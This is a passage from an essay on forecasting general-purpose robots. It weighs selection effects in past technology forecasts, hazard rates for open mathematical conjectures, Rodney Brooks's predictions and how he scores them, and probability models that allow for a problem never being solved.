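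About 30% of the goals remained unmet, and Yokoo found that this share didn't shrink over time. Technical problems were the most common reason, but cost was a major obstacle in fields such as energy and transport. In the fourth and fifth surveys, a rival technology had overtaken around 30% of the unmet goals. Even the technical failures, such as the lack of an HIV vaccine, don't show that people can't succeed, so the share of goals beyond human reach is probably well below 30%. But this estimate covers only goals that experts thought worth putting on a thirty-year list, and they probably left out the ones that seemed hopeless.

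The surveys also show how goals change when people fail to reach them. In 1987 and 1992, experts expected large solar cells made of amorphous silicon to convert more than 20% of sunlight into electricity. Engineers hadn't achieved this by 2009, and that year's survey listed efficient thin-film cells as a goal without naming the material. Other goals stayed the same, but their expected dates moved later. In 1977, experts expected that a way to stop cancers from spreading would exist by 1993. In 2009, they expected a drug for this by 2023, so the expected date had moved 30 years later in 32 years.

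An American list of forecasts from 1967 was less accurate than the Japanese surveys. In *The Year 2000*, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that a panel of eight experts judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. The panel rated "pervasive business use of computers" as accurate, and human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives as inaccurate. Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener probably expected 90 to 95% of the list to come true.

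The results varied greatly between fields. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), the study that assembled the panel, found that about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, far more than in the list as a whole. The economist Kay, looking back at the same book, suggests that rapid change in electronics may have led people to overestimate how fast the rest of the world is changing. He also points out that automated grocery shops were technically feasible but people didn't want them.

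A forecast for robots therefore depends heavily on the reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a rate of success. A general-purpose robot is both a computing problem and a new kind of physical machine. A forecaster who treats it as a computing problem might start from 80%, and one who treats it as a new kind of machine would start much lower. In *The Myth Buster*, a Newsweek article, Brooks argued that the price of robots that lift things won't fall the way the cost of computing has. But a robot that costs as much as a car could still be general-purpose. Most of the remaining difficulty seems to be in control, which engineers now tackle with trained neural networks, so the record of computing is relevant to much of the problem, though it is little help in predicting whether a robot's hand will last a year.

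### How long mathematical problems stay open

A mathematical conjecture has an exact statement, so nobody can quietly make the goal easier. In 2010, two writers for New Scientist looked at how long 18 solved problems had stayed open and used this to estimate when someone would settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. They estimated an even chance that it would be settled by 2024. A reader complained that they had looked only at problems that mathematicians had solved.

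Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, tried to do better with 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, of which mathematicians had settled 60. They estimated a hazard rate of about 1% a year. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that someone solves a problem, given that it is still open. They warned that the data were too thin for firm conclusions, but their best guess for P versus NP by 2024 was 41%. They said they had allowed for growth in the number of mathematicians. A constant 1% a year gives the same figure if one starts counting in 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem:

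1 − 0.99^53 ≈ 41%

By 2012, however, the problem had already survived for 41 years. The chance that someone would solve it in the remaining 12 was much lower:

1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 11%

The year 2024 passed without a solution.

Bergal estimates in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that half of all remembered conjectures are still open 117 years after they were posed, which corresponds to a hazard rate of about 0.6% a year. Relying on remembered conjectures can make people look either more or less capable than they are. People may forget old conjectures that nobody ever solved, which makes conjectures look easier than they were. But especially hard conjectures are also more likely to become famous, and Hisano and Sornette suspect that their list lacks many conjectures that took only years or a few decades to prove.

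Neither estimate would have led anyone to expect what happened in 2026. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for solving seven problems, including P versus NP and the Riemann hypothesis. Because the institute chose the problems in advance, it could not have selected them for having turned out to be easy. Mathematicians solved one in the first 25 years. AI systems then solved or helped to solve two more within three months. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the blogger thezvi quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who notes that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters had expected one in 2035.

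The jump goes well beyond the prize problems. djbinder (2026) writes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems when he died in 1996. Willems, who tracks them in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, reports that the resolved share has risen from 35.5% to 47.2%. The hazard rate rose because mathematicians had a new kind of help, which no study of earlier waiting times could have revealed.

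AI companies' results can have selection effects of their own. In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 papers on 372 problems that its agents had solved or partly solved. Anyone who read only the papers would see one success after another. But OpenAI had given the agents about 4,000 problems, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out that it released no data on which ones had defeated them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% of the 372 were full solutions:

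0.63 × 372 / 4,000 ≈ 6%

That is still an impressive result for a few weeks' work, and the other 94% may also be within reach. In the same release, OpenAI reported progress on the Riemann hypothesis but no proof (Hindustan Times, *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, 2026). Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis about six weeks later.

### What the optimist can still claim

Selection effects weaken the argument from past success without making it worthless. If half of the goals that experts consider worth forecasting were beyond human reach, people could hardly have at least partly achieved 70% of Japan's goals. A complete list of attempts can therefore set an upper limit on how common unreachable goals are. A general-purpose robot could still be an exception, but anyone who thinks so needs a reason that doesn't apply equally to the goals people have reached.

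The existence of human hands strengthens the optimist's case because it removes one possible reason for failure. Perpetual motion machines violate the laws of physics, but hands do not. Their existence is weaker evidence about what designers can do, since hands evolved without a designer. Similarly, physicists knew from the Sun that fusion was possible, but they could not tell from this how long it would take to build a fusion power station.

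Optimists can also point to many problems that people wrongly declared impossible to solve. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people would never learn the chemical composition of the stars. About 25 years later, scientists worked out how to determine it from starlight. Around the time of the Wrights' first flight, the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could produce a practical flying machine. In 1960 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a pioneer of machine translation, declared that no imaginable program could work out that the pen in "the box was in the pen" is a small enclosure rather than a writing tool, but language models now do this easily.

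Comte's mistake is the most relevant to Brooks because he was describing a limit on human knowledge, not a law of nature. But this record also has a selection effect, because people repeat the confident predictions that turned out to be foolish and rarely mention the sound ones. The French Academy of Sciences rightly stopped considering perpetual motion machines in 1775. In 1882, after some two thousand years of attempts, Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that nobody can construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass.

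Perpetual motion and squaring the circle are impossible for any mind. Nobody has a comparable list of problems that are solvable but too hard for people, because it is hard to see how anyone could confirm that a problem belongs on it. People might still solve any problem that remains unsolved. The lack of confirmed examples is therefore only weak evidence that no such problems exist.

### A parallel in the philosophy of science

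The philosopher Kyle Stanford draws a more pessimistic lesson from history in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists often accept a theory because it fits the evidence better than any rival they can think of, which is risky if there are good rivals they haven't thought of. According to Votsis's review of the book, Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of theories that the evidence of their day supported about as well as the ones they accepted. Newton's contemporaries, for example, never thought of relativity, though their observations fitted it too. Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably also overlooking serious alternatives. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives.

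The possibility of unconceived alternatives is a reason for scientists to be less confident in a theory, but it can give hope to an engineer who has run out of designs, because a design that nobody has thought of may work. Stanford's cases make Brooks's missing "juice" more plausible, since they show whole communities of capable people overlooking an idea for generations. But his cases can include only theories that somebody eventually thought of, so they support the view that unconceived ideas are common without showing that any idea is inconceivable.

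Philosophers disagree about how much Stanford adds to an older argument, the pessimistic induction, which holds that many successful past theories turned out to be false, so today's probably will too. Chakravartty thinks a good answer to the older argument would also answer Stanford's. Magnus (2009) disagrees, because Stanford's version explains why science falls short when it does. *A conceptual problem for Stanford’s New Induction* raises a different difficulty, that nobody has precisely defined which unconceived alternatives are relevant. Relevance is easier to define in engineering, where any design that can do the task, such as laundry, counts.

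The reply most relevant to robotics is Dellsén's argument, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, that the chance of an overlooked rival depends on how a scientific community is organised and how long ago the theory appeared. A small community whose members share the same training could miss a good idea for decades, and is more likely to miss it than a large, varied community that has searched for just as long. Robotics has only recently become a large field, so its earlier failure to find the right ideas is weaker evidence of a cognitive limit than the number of years suggests.

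### Sceptics extrapolate too

On 1 August 2026, Brooks published his own induction from the history of technology. He distinguishes four time scales:

1. Research on a new idea takes ten to twenty years, and sometimes far longer. The first mathematical models of neurons date from 1943, but neural networks didn't take over image labelling until 2012, and today's language models took another decade.
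2. Hype can appear within months. In mid-2025, no buses in San Francisco carried advertisements for AI agents, and a year later nearly all the AI advertisements on buses were for agents.
3. Large-scale deployment typically takes twenty years or more, even for software. Linux, a free version of the Unix operating system, appeared in 1991, but Microsoft didn't adopt it until 2012.
4. A technology reshapes the world's economy only after more than fifty years of large-scale use, as electricity in homes and shipping containers did.

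Brooks thinks that people make absurd forecasts when they confuse time scales, for instance by expecting a supply chain to move as fast as hype. *Deployment at scale takes decades* gives an example of a slower time scale from his own work, a contribution to a field that is now central to drones and mobile robots. It took thirty years to start becoming practical.

A reader asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, so that generative AI might need ten years instead of the fifty that the car needed. Brooks answered that people had made the same "this time is different" mistake in all his examples. He is right that wanting to live in special times is no evidence that we do. But his examples are also a selection. Three-quarters of American adults had a smartphone within ten years of the first iPhone. Smartphones relied on mobile networks that had taken decades to build, but robots can also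 draw on older industries, including those that make batteries, cameras and cars.

The technologies that reshaped economies all worked in the end, so they are evidence of how long success takes to spread, not of whether people will succeed at all. Brooks's time scales therefore support a forecast of "later than expected" but not one of "never by human effort".

Brooks has himself extrapolated too far. In 2021 he told Fridman that a driverless taxi service between any two points in San Francisco was certainly more than ten years away. Waymo was selling rides in the city two years later, and by August 2026 it had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles there. Brooks took one home that summer. It dropped him somewhere other than his house, even after he had spent more than 20 minutes with customer support. The service still falls short of what he and Fridman had discussed, but it came much closer,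 much sooner, than he thought possible.

A past rate is a reasonable guide to the future when the things that produced it are still at work. Mathematicians had settled conjectures at a slow and fairly steady rate, but that rate stopped being a good guide when AI systems joined them. It would have been wrong to dismiss a predicted change in the rate as the "this time is different" mistake. AI could likewise shorten the search for new ideas in robotics, although physical tests will slow it down. An optimist who extends the recent gains in robots' success rates is assuming that data and computing power will keep growing and that the remaining tasks are similar to the ones robots have already learned.

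Brooks's argument about deployment is stronger. Earlier machines spread slowly because factories and repair services had to be set up, safety rules written and customers' habits changed, and a home robot will require all of this too. Even if someone found the missing idea tomorrow, a manufacturer would still have to build millions of robot hands and find people to repair them.

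## How the possibility of an unreachable problem changes a forecast

The record of past goals limits how common unreachable problems can be, but it can't rule out that the general-purpose robot is one. A forecaster has to decide how likely it is that the robot is unreachable and how much that possibility should change the date. Brooks makes a forecast in the 2020 essay that compares AI with space travel, even though he argues there that nobody can estimate how hard human-level intelligence will be to achieve.

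Brooks compares AI research to the history of flight. He likens the work of the decades after 1956 to balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, to the engine that made powered flight possible. He expects this technology to change the world as much as aeroplanes did. But he compares reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, which no improved aeroplane can do. Someone will have to invent the equivalent of rockets, and nobody knows how much gravity they must overcome.

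The mathematics of rockets shows how much can depend on such an unknown. A rocket that burns hydrogen expels its exhaust at about 4.4 kilometres a second, and it must be able to gain about 9.4 kilometres a second to reach orbit around the Earth. If it drops no stages on the way, its mass with fuel has to be this many times its mass without:

e^(9.4 / 4.4) ≈ 8

On a planet of the same density but twice the diameter, the rocket would need twice the speed, and the ratio would be about 72. At four times the diameter, it would be about 5,000. A forecaster who was wrong about the planet's size by a factor of four would be wrong about the ratio by a factor of about 600. Nobody knows whether the difficulty of intelligence or dexterity grows like this, but if it does, the work could be hundreds of times harder or easier than people expect.

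Brooks mentions only the harder case. He concludes that human-level intelligence will be out of reach for "a long, long time", and admits that he started with this belief and then found an analogy to fit it, a gravity well of unknown depth. The analogy doesn't support the belief, because the well may also be shallow.

### Putting "never" into the numbers

A mixture forecast combines two possibilities. With probability q, the problem is beyond human reach and human effort never solves it. Otherwise people can solve it, and in each year that it remains open they have the same chance of doing so, the hazard rate h. The chance that nobody has succeeded after T years is then:

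q + (1 − q)e^(−hT)

The second part is the chance that people could solve the problem but haven't yet. It shrinks every year, while q stays the same, so "beyond reach" makes up a growing share of the total. After T years without success, the probability that the problem is beyond reach is:

new q = q / (q + (1 − q)e^(−hT))

Suppose that a forecaster in the mid-1960s, soon after Heinrich Ernst's robot arm stacked its blocks, gave a 10% chance that general-purpose robots were beyond human reach, and otherwise a 3% chance of success each year. Sixty years later, the first figure should have risen to:

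0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × e^(−1.8)) ≈ 40%

The rest of the forecast changes too:

| | At the start | After 60 years without success |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the problem is beyond reach | 10% | 40% |
| Chance of success in the next ten years | 23% | 15.5% |
| Years until success is as likely as not | 27 | 60 |

A forecaster who had ruled out "never" would have given a 26% chance of success within the next ten years and a median wait of 23 years. That forecaster would give the same figures today, because past failures don't change a known constant rate.

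In this example, the chance of success in the next decade falls by a third, but the median wait more than doubles. The possibility of an unreachable problem therefore affects forecasts about the next century much more than forecasts about the next few years. After 73 years without success, q would pass 50%, and there would be no median date.

The result also depends on how fast the forecaster expected success. If the expected rate is 0.3% a year instead of 3%, sixty years of failure is unsurprising, and q rises only from 10% to 12%. A forecaster unsure which rate is right might initially give each a 45% probability and "beyond reach" the remaining 10%. After sixty years of failure, the probability of the faster rate falls to 14%, that of the slower rate rises to 68%, and that of "beyond reach" rises to only 18%.

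Most of the evidence from failure thus supports "very slow" rather than "never". The chance of success in the next ten years is then about 5.5%, far lower than in the first example, even though "never" is less than half as likely. A forecast for this decade therefore depends more on the hazard rate than on the probability of "never".

### Why a constant rate misleads

The mixture forecast counts a year of failure in 1970 as heavily as one in 2025. But early roboticists had slow computers and almost no data, so they had little chance of success even if the problem was within human reach. Suppose that the rate was 0.3% a year for the first fifty years and 3% for the last ten. The hazard adds up to 0.45, as much as fifteen years at the full rate:

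0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × e^(−0.45)) ≈ 15%

Sixty years of failure raise the probability that the problem is unreachable (q) from 10% to 15%, rather than to 40%. The chance of success in the next ten years is 22%.

The rate may also keep rising as data, computing power and help from AI increase. Bergal found that famous mathematical conjectures seemed to be solved at a constant rate, but that was before AI systems began to solve them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten mathematical problems on which the main results had not advanced for at least a decade, and it said each solution had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, points out that the company didn't say how many problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve. Nobody can calculate the new rate without that number.

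If something similar tripled the rate for robots to 9% a year, the chance of success within ten years would be about 50%. The rate would probably rise less than that, because robots need slow physical tests. But a higher rate would make failure much stronger evidence for Brooks's worry. Ten more years without success at 9% a year would raise q from 15% to 30%, a bigger increase than in the previous sixty years.

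In these calculations, q is the probability that the problem is beyond human reach. A forecast of when robots arrive also needs the probability that, in that case, machines that think better than people would solve it. If q is 15% and this second probability is 50%, the probability that nobody ever builds a general-purpose robot is 7.5%.

### What partial progress does to the estimate

A reader of Brooks's essay objected that many useful machines lie between today's AI and human-level intelligence, whereas only empty space lies between the Earth and the Moon. The reader preferred a comparison with chemistry. People once believed that organic molecules required a vital force, but chemists gradually learned to make more and more complicated ones.

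Steps like these are evidence about q if they are more likely when the whole problem is within reach. Suppose that the progress robots have made would have had an 80% chance of happening if people can build a general-purpose robot, and a 20% chance if they can't. Then q falls from 15% to:

(0.15 × 0.20) / (0.15 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.80) ≈ 4%

A sceptic can reply that people would make the same early progress whether or not they were going to get stuck later. The two chances would then be equal, and q would stay at 15%. Whether the sceptic is right depends on whether robots have only become better at easy things or have begun to make progress on whatever makes the problem hard.

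Yann Rivière and Jean-Stanislas Denain of the research group Epoch AI think the hard part is transfer, which means coping with new objects, places and tasks without extensive retraining. In *Where Autonomy Works* (2026), they found that robots had shown transfer in folding laundry and tidying, but hardly at all in the other household tasks they examined. No robot had attempted a complete recipe. The closest any came to assembling flat-pack furniture was holding planks in position while a person drove all the screws.

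This is some progress on the right thing, so the sceptic seems wrong to treat it as equally likely whether or not the problem is within reach. But 80% against 20% seems too generous. If the progress was twice as likely with the problem within reach, q would fall from 15% to about 8%. Readers can reasonably choose other numbers, as long as they count the progress of the last few years as well as the sixty years of failure.

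### A forecast for someone who knows almost nothing

Forecasters still need a way to choose their starting probabilities. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) tried to find one for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and learned each year only how much effort had gone into the field and that nobody had built AGI yet.

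The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases. He asked how confident someone should be that the Sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen on each of the past N days. His answer was (N + 1)/(N + 2), which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Applied to 64 years without AGI, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036.

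But Laplace's rule also implies that the researchers of 1956 should have given themselves a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten years, as Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2022) points out. Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a much smaller number. If the chance in the first year was 1/X, then after n failures his preferred version of the rule puts the chance for the next year at:

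1 / (X + n)

To choose X, he looked at how often people had achieved comparable goals, including building technologies that a scientific field was explicitly pursuing, inventing things that transformed work, and resolving mathematical conjectures. He settled on a range from 100 to 1,000. With X at 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4%.

He also tried counting effort instead of years. The chance by 2036 is 8% if each 1% increase in the total work done by researchers counts as one attempt, and 15% if each 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI systems does. Both figures are higher than the one from counting years because he expected effort to grow quickly. Combining the methods gave him 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

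Davidson also used a mixture forecast, giving some initial weight to AGI being impossible and increasing it for every year of failure. With X at 300, an initial weight of 20% grows only to 23% after 64 years, and including it lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.2%. With X at 10, the same initial 20% rises to 67%. He took this as a sign that 10 is too low a value for X, not that AGI is probably impossible. His central estimate started with 10% on "impossible".

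He finds that a long record of failure can't justify great pessimism by itself, which is his most useful finding for Brooks's question. With X at 1,000, the chance of success in any 16-year period would have been 1.6% before research began, and 64 years of failure reduce it only to 1.5%. Someone who gives such a low figure must have believed from the start that the problem would take many centuries, and needs a reason for that belief.

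The same rule can be applied to robots, starting from 1961, the year of Ernst's arm. With X between 100 and 1,000, it gives a 1% to 6% chance of success in the next ten years. This is far below most current forecasts because the rule leaves out how close people are to success. Epoch AI lists this omission as one of the rule's main weaknesses. In 2021 it probably made the near-term figures for AGI too high, since AI systems were nowhere near doing every cognitive task. Five years later, it more likely makes them too low.

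Davidson also warns against the popular shortcut of assuming that something that has lasted Y years will last about another Y. A building that has stood for one month will probably stand for much longer than another month, because most buildings do. In the worked example above, the median wait after sixty years of failure is another sixty years, but this is a coincidence of the chosen rates.

### Ignorance points to early dates as well

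Suppose a forecaster knows only that a solution will take between one and 1,000 more years. If each tenfold range is equally likely, the chance is one-third that the solution will take up to ten years, one-third that it will take between ten and 100, and one-third that it will take longer. If each year is equally likely instead, the chance of success within ten years is below 1%.

Both express ignorance, but they give very different results. Tenfold ranges seem more suitable when people don't know even roughly how hard a problem is, but choosing them is already a judgement. Ignorance therefore can't support a confident forecast of either "not for decades" or "by 2032", and both would need evidence about robots.

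Brooks has followed this principle elsewhere. On the last day of 2017, he considered predicting that the price of Bitcoin, then above $12,000, would fall to $200. He recalled in his January 2026 scorecard that he left the prediction out because he had no expertise in the subject.

He does have expertise in robotics, and he gives specific reasons for doubting that capable humanoids will arrive soon. He wrote in the scorecard that every company's plan for putting humanoids into customers' homes involved a person operating them remotely. The grasping in their videos was too slow to be useful, and none of the robots could steady an elderly person who was walking or getting out of bed. Observations like these justify a low probability for the next few years. They are much weaker evidence about 2050, and no evidence that capable humanoids will never arrive, because companies may fix the faults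 one by one.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Few forecasts directly address whether something will ever happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey conducted in April and May, comes close. Respondents estimated the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and then gave a date assuming that this happens. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

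The median expert gave an 80% chance and, on that assumption, a date of 2050. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, also gave 80%, with a date of 2047. The remaining 20% covers AGI after 2100, no AGI ever, and a panel that can't agree. The experts also gave a 25% chance of a date by 2039 and 75% by 2065, again assuming that it happens. One can combine these answers roughly:

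- by 2039: 0.80 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.80 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.80 × 75% = 60%

The overall chance passes 50% in about 2057, so allowing a 20% chance of "never or much later" pushes back the experts' median date by only about seven years.

The panel may have underestimated how fast AI would improve. When the survey opened, the best model had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours. The median expert expected that task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but a new model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

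An earlier survey of AI researchers also covered physical work, because it asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts, a research project that compares such surveys, lists the 2023 results as a 10% chance by 2027, 50% by 2047 and 90% by 2186. The last date shows that many researchers thought the wait could be very long.

The wording of the question affects whether people can express "never". According to AI Impacts, some respondents were asked for the year when the chance would reach a given level, while others were asked for the chance by a given year. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that machines will never do everything cannot name a year when the chance reaches 90%, but can answer 80% for any distant year.

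Forecasts specifically about robots come mostly from websites where the public can make predictions. In October 2025, 53 forecasters on Metaculus (2024) expected a reliable, general household robot in August 2032, with the middle half of their forecast spanning April 2029 to June 2038. In December 2025, Manifold's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* gave a 49% chance of one before 2030, down from 67% at the start of the year. The Metaculus dates imply a chance of only about 30% by then, nearly 20 percentage points lower on much the same question.

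Some of the forecasts are also hard to reconcile. The Metaculus estimate for a robot that can change a nappy was July 2041, nine years after the general household robot, which makes sense only if "general" excludes some important chores. In July 2026, its estimate for robots that could build a small house unaided was August 2032. House-building must be much harder than most housework, so small groups of forecasters are probably thinking about these questions differently.

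Sentiment can also change quickly. The Metaculus forecast for *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning* rose from 45% in October 2025 to 74% in July 2026. The question is about a robot that learns new tasks from video and costs less than $20,000. Many humanoids are already below that price, and a robot could meet the full description without being able to do most physical work.

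In a "before 2030" question, 2031 and never both count as "no". A question about the date can sometimes separate them. Metaculus' *When will a humanoid robot be created that the general public judges* (2023) is about humanoids that people can't tell from humans. Forecasters expected one in 2050, but also gave a 13.2% probability to a date after 2100, which includes "never". That goal is harder than a general-purpose robot in one respect, since a general-purpose robot doesn't need to pass for a person.

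Banks and manufacturers usually forecast sales. Fortune (2026) reports that Bank of America expects makers to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million a year by 2030. Brooks cites the head of a humanoid company who expects the robots to be in 10% of American households by 2030, which would be about 13 million robots. Even if factories worldwide shipped 1.2 million every year from 2026 to 2030, they would make only six million. A warehouse could buy thousands of humanoids to do a single job, so strong sales wouldn't show that anybody had built a general-purpose robot.

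### Brooks's dates and how he scores them

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a long list of dated predictions and promised to review them every year until 1 January 2050, a few days after his 95th birthday. He labelled most of them NET, for "no earlier than" a given year. He gave others a "by" year and labelled a few NIML, for "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

In the revision of 26 July 2026, Brooks settled seven predictions before their dates had passed. Two of them said that certain robots would come no earlier than 2028: robots that can help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and deployed robots that carry a parcel from a van into a house. He saw no repeatable demonstration of either, so he counted both predictions as correct 18 months early.

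Three more of the seven predictions are about cars: driverless taxis won't serve fifty large American cities before 2028, no city will reserve a district for driverless cars before 2027, and electric cars won't reach 30% of American sales before 2027. The other two are about space tourism, and one was wrong. Brooks had predicted tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, but in January Blue Origin paused its flights for two years.

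Scoring predictions early is reasonable when the outcome is no longer in doubt. The larger problem is that a "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the event happens too soon. It counts as correct if the machine is built a year after the date, a century after it, or never. Brooks now calls his dates for people on Mars "wildly optimistic", yet he expects to mark them as "not wrong" when 2032 and 2036 arrive. His record is good evidence that other people's near-term promises were too hopeful, but weak evidence about how long anything will take.

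He has several open predictions about robots:

- a machine with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse, no earlier than 2030
- a robot that can get around almost any American home, no earlier than 2030 as an expensive product and 2035 as an affordable one
- a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog, no earlier than 2048
- a robot that understands its own existence or that of people as a six-year-old does, not in his lifetime

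Brooks thinks the dates for the home robot are "in real danger" because no laboratory has demonstrated one. A delay can't make a literal "no earlier than" date wrong, so he seems to treat these years partly as his best guesses, which makes them more informative than the label suggests.

Brooks states in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* that none of his predictions concerns what happens after the ten years are up, so they don't settle whether general-purpose robots can ever be built. One prediction is that the dexterity of working robots will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. In the scorecard, Brooks adds that dexterity could improve markedly and still be pathetic, so two people could watch the same robot in 2036 and disagree about whether he was right.

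Forecasts are even harder to score when the meanings of words change. "Flying cars" once meant cars that could also fly, but companies now use the term for electric helicopters that have no wheels. Driverless taxis were supposed to drive themselves, but Waymo's get advice from people in remote centres, and gig workers come to shut doors that passengers leave open. Brooks uses the category "hemming and hawing" for things that look like the promised achievement but, in his view, aren't.

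Brooks is right about the taxis, since the companies did promise more. But a forecaster who judges his own predictions can use such a category to protect almost any sceptical one. Brooks doesn't always use it in his own favour. For the fifty-city prediction, he agreed to count taxis that receive remote help. He still ruled out fifty cities by the end of 2027, because Waymo served five large cities in 2025 and planned to serve ten in 2026.

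He expects the meaning of "humanoid robot" to change too. He thinks future humanoids will have wheels and between one and three arms, some ending in suction cups, and that each type will do a specialised job. Forecasts of millions of humanoids could then come true without anyone building a general-purpose robot. A useful forecast would specify how many kinds of task the robot must do, in how many unfamiliar homes, and how often a person may help.

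Brooks's older guess for human-level AI is even harder to interpret. For a 2018 book of interviews, the writer Martin Ford asked leading AI researchers for the year by which there would be at least a 50% chance of AGI. The 18 guesses listed by Packt (2018) range from 2029, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, to 2200, by Brooks. Brooks also told Ford that machines would be only as clever as a mouse by 2029, according to Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018). Five other researchers declined to guess. Many interviewees said the path was too uncertain and the number of obstacles unknown, so the guesses may leave out some of the researchers who took that uncertainty most seriously.

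Luckbox's *When Will Science Achieve AI* (2019) gives the average guess as 2099. Without Brooks, the average would have been about 2093. He has said he usually predicts a wait ten or twenty times as long as the next most pessimistic person does, but in this group his guess of 182 years was less than two and a half times the others' average. His more recent estimate of another 300 years puts the date even later.

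We can't tell from Brooks's guess of 2200 whether he thought the problem might be unreachable. If success is certain eventually, a median of 182 years implies a hazard rate of about 0.4% a year and a 3.7% chance of success in the first ten years. If there is a 30% chance that people can never solve the problem, the same median requires a higher rate, about 0.7% a year, and the chance in the first ten years is 4.7%. The forecasts differ by only one percentage point for the first decade, but the chance of success by 2500 is 84% in the first forecast and 67% in the second.
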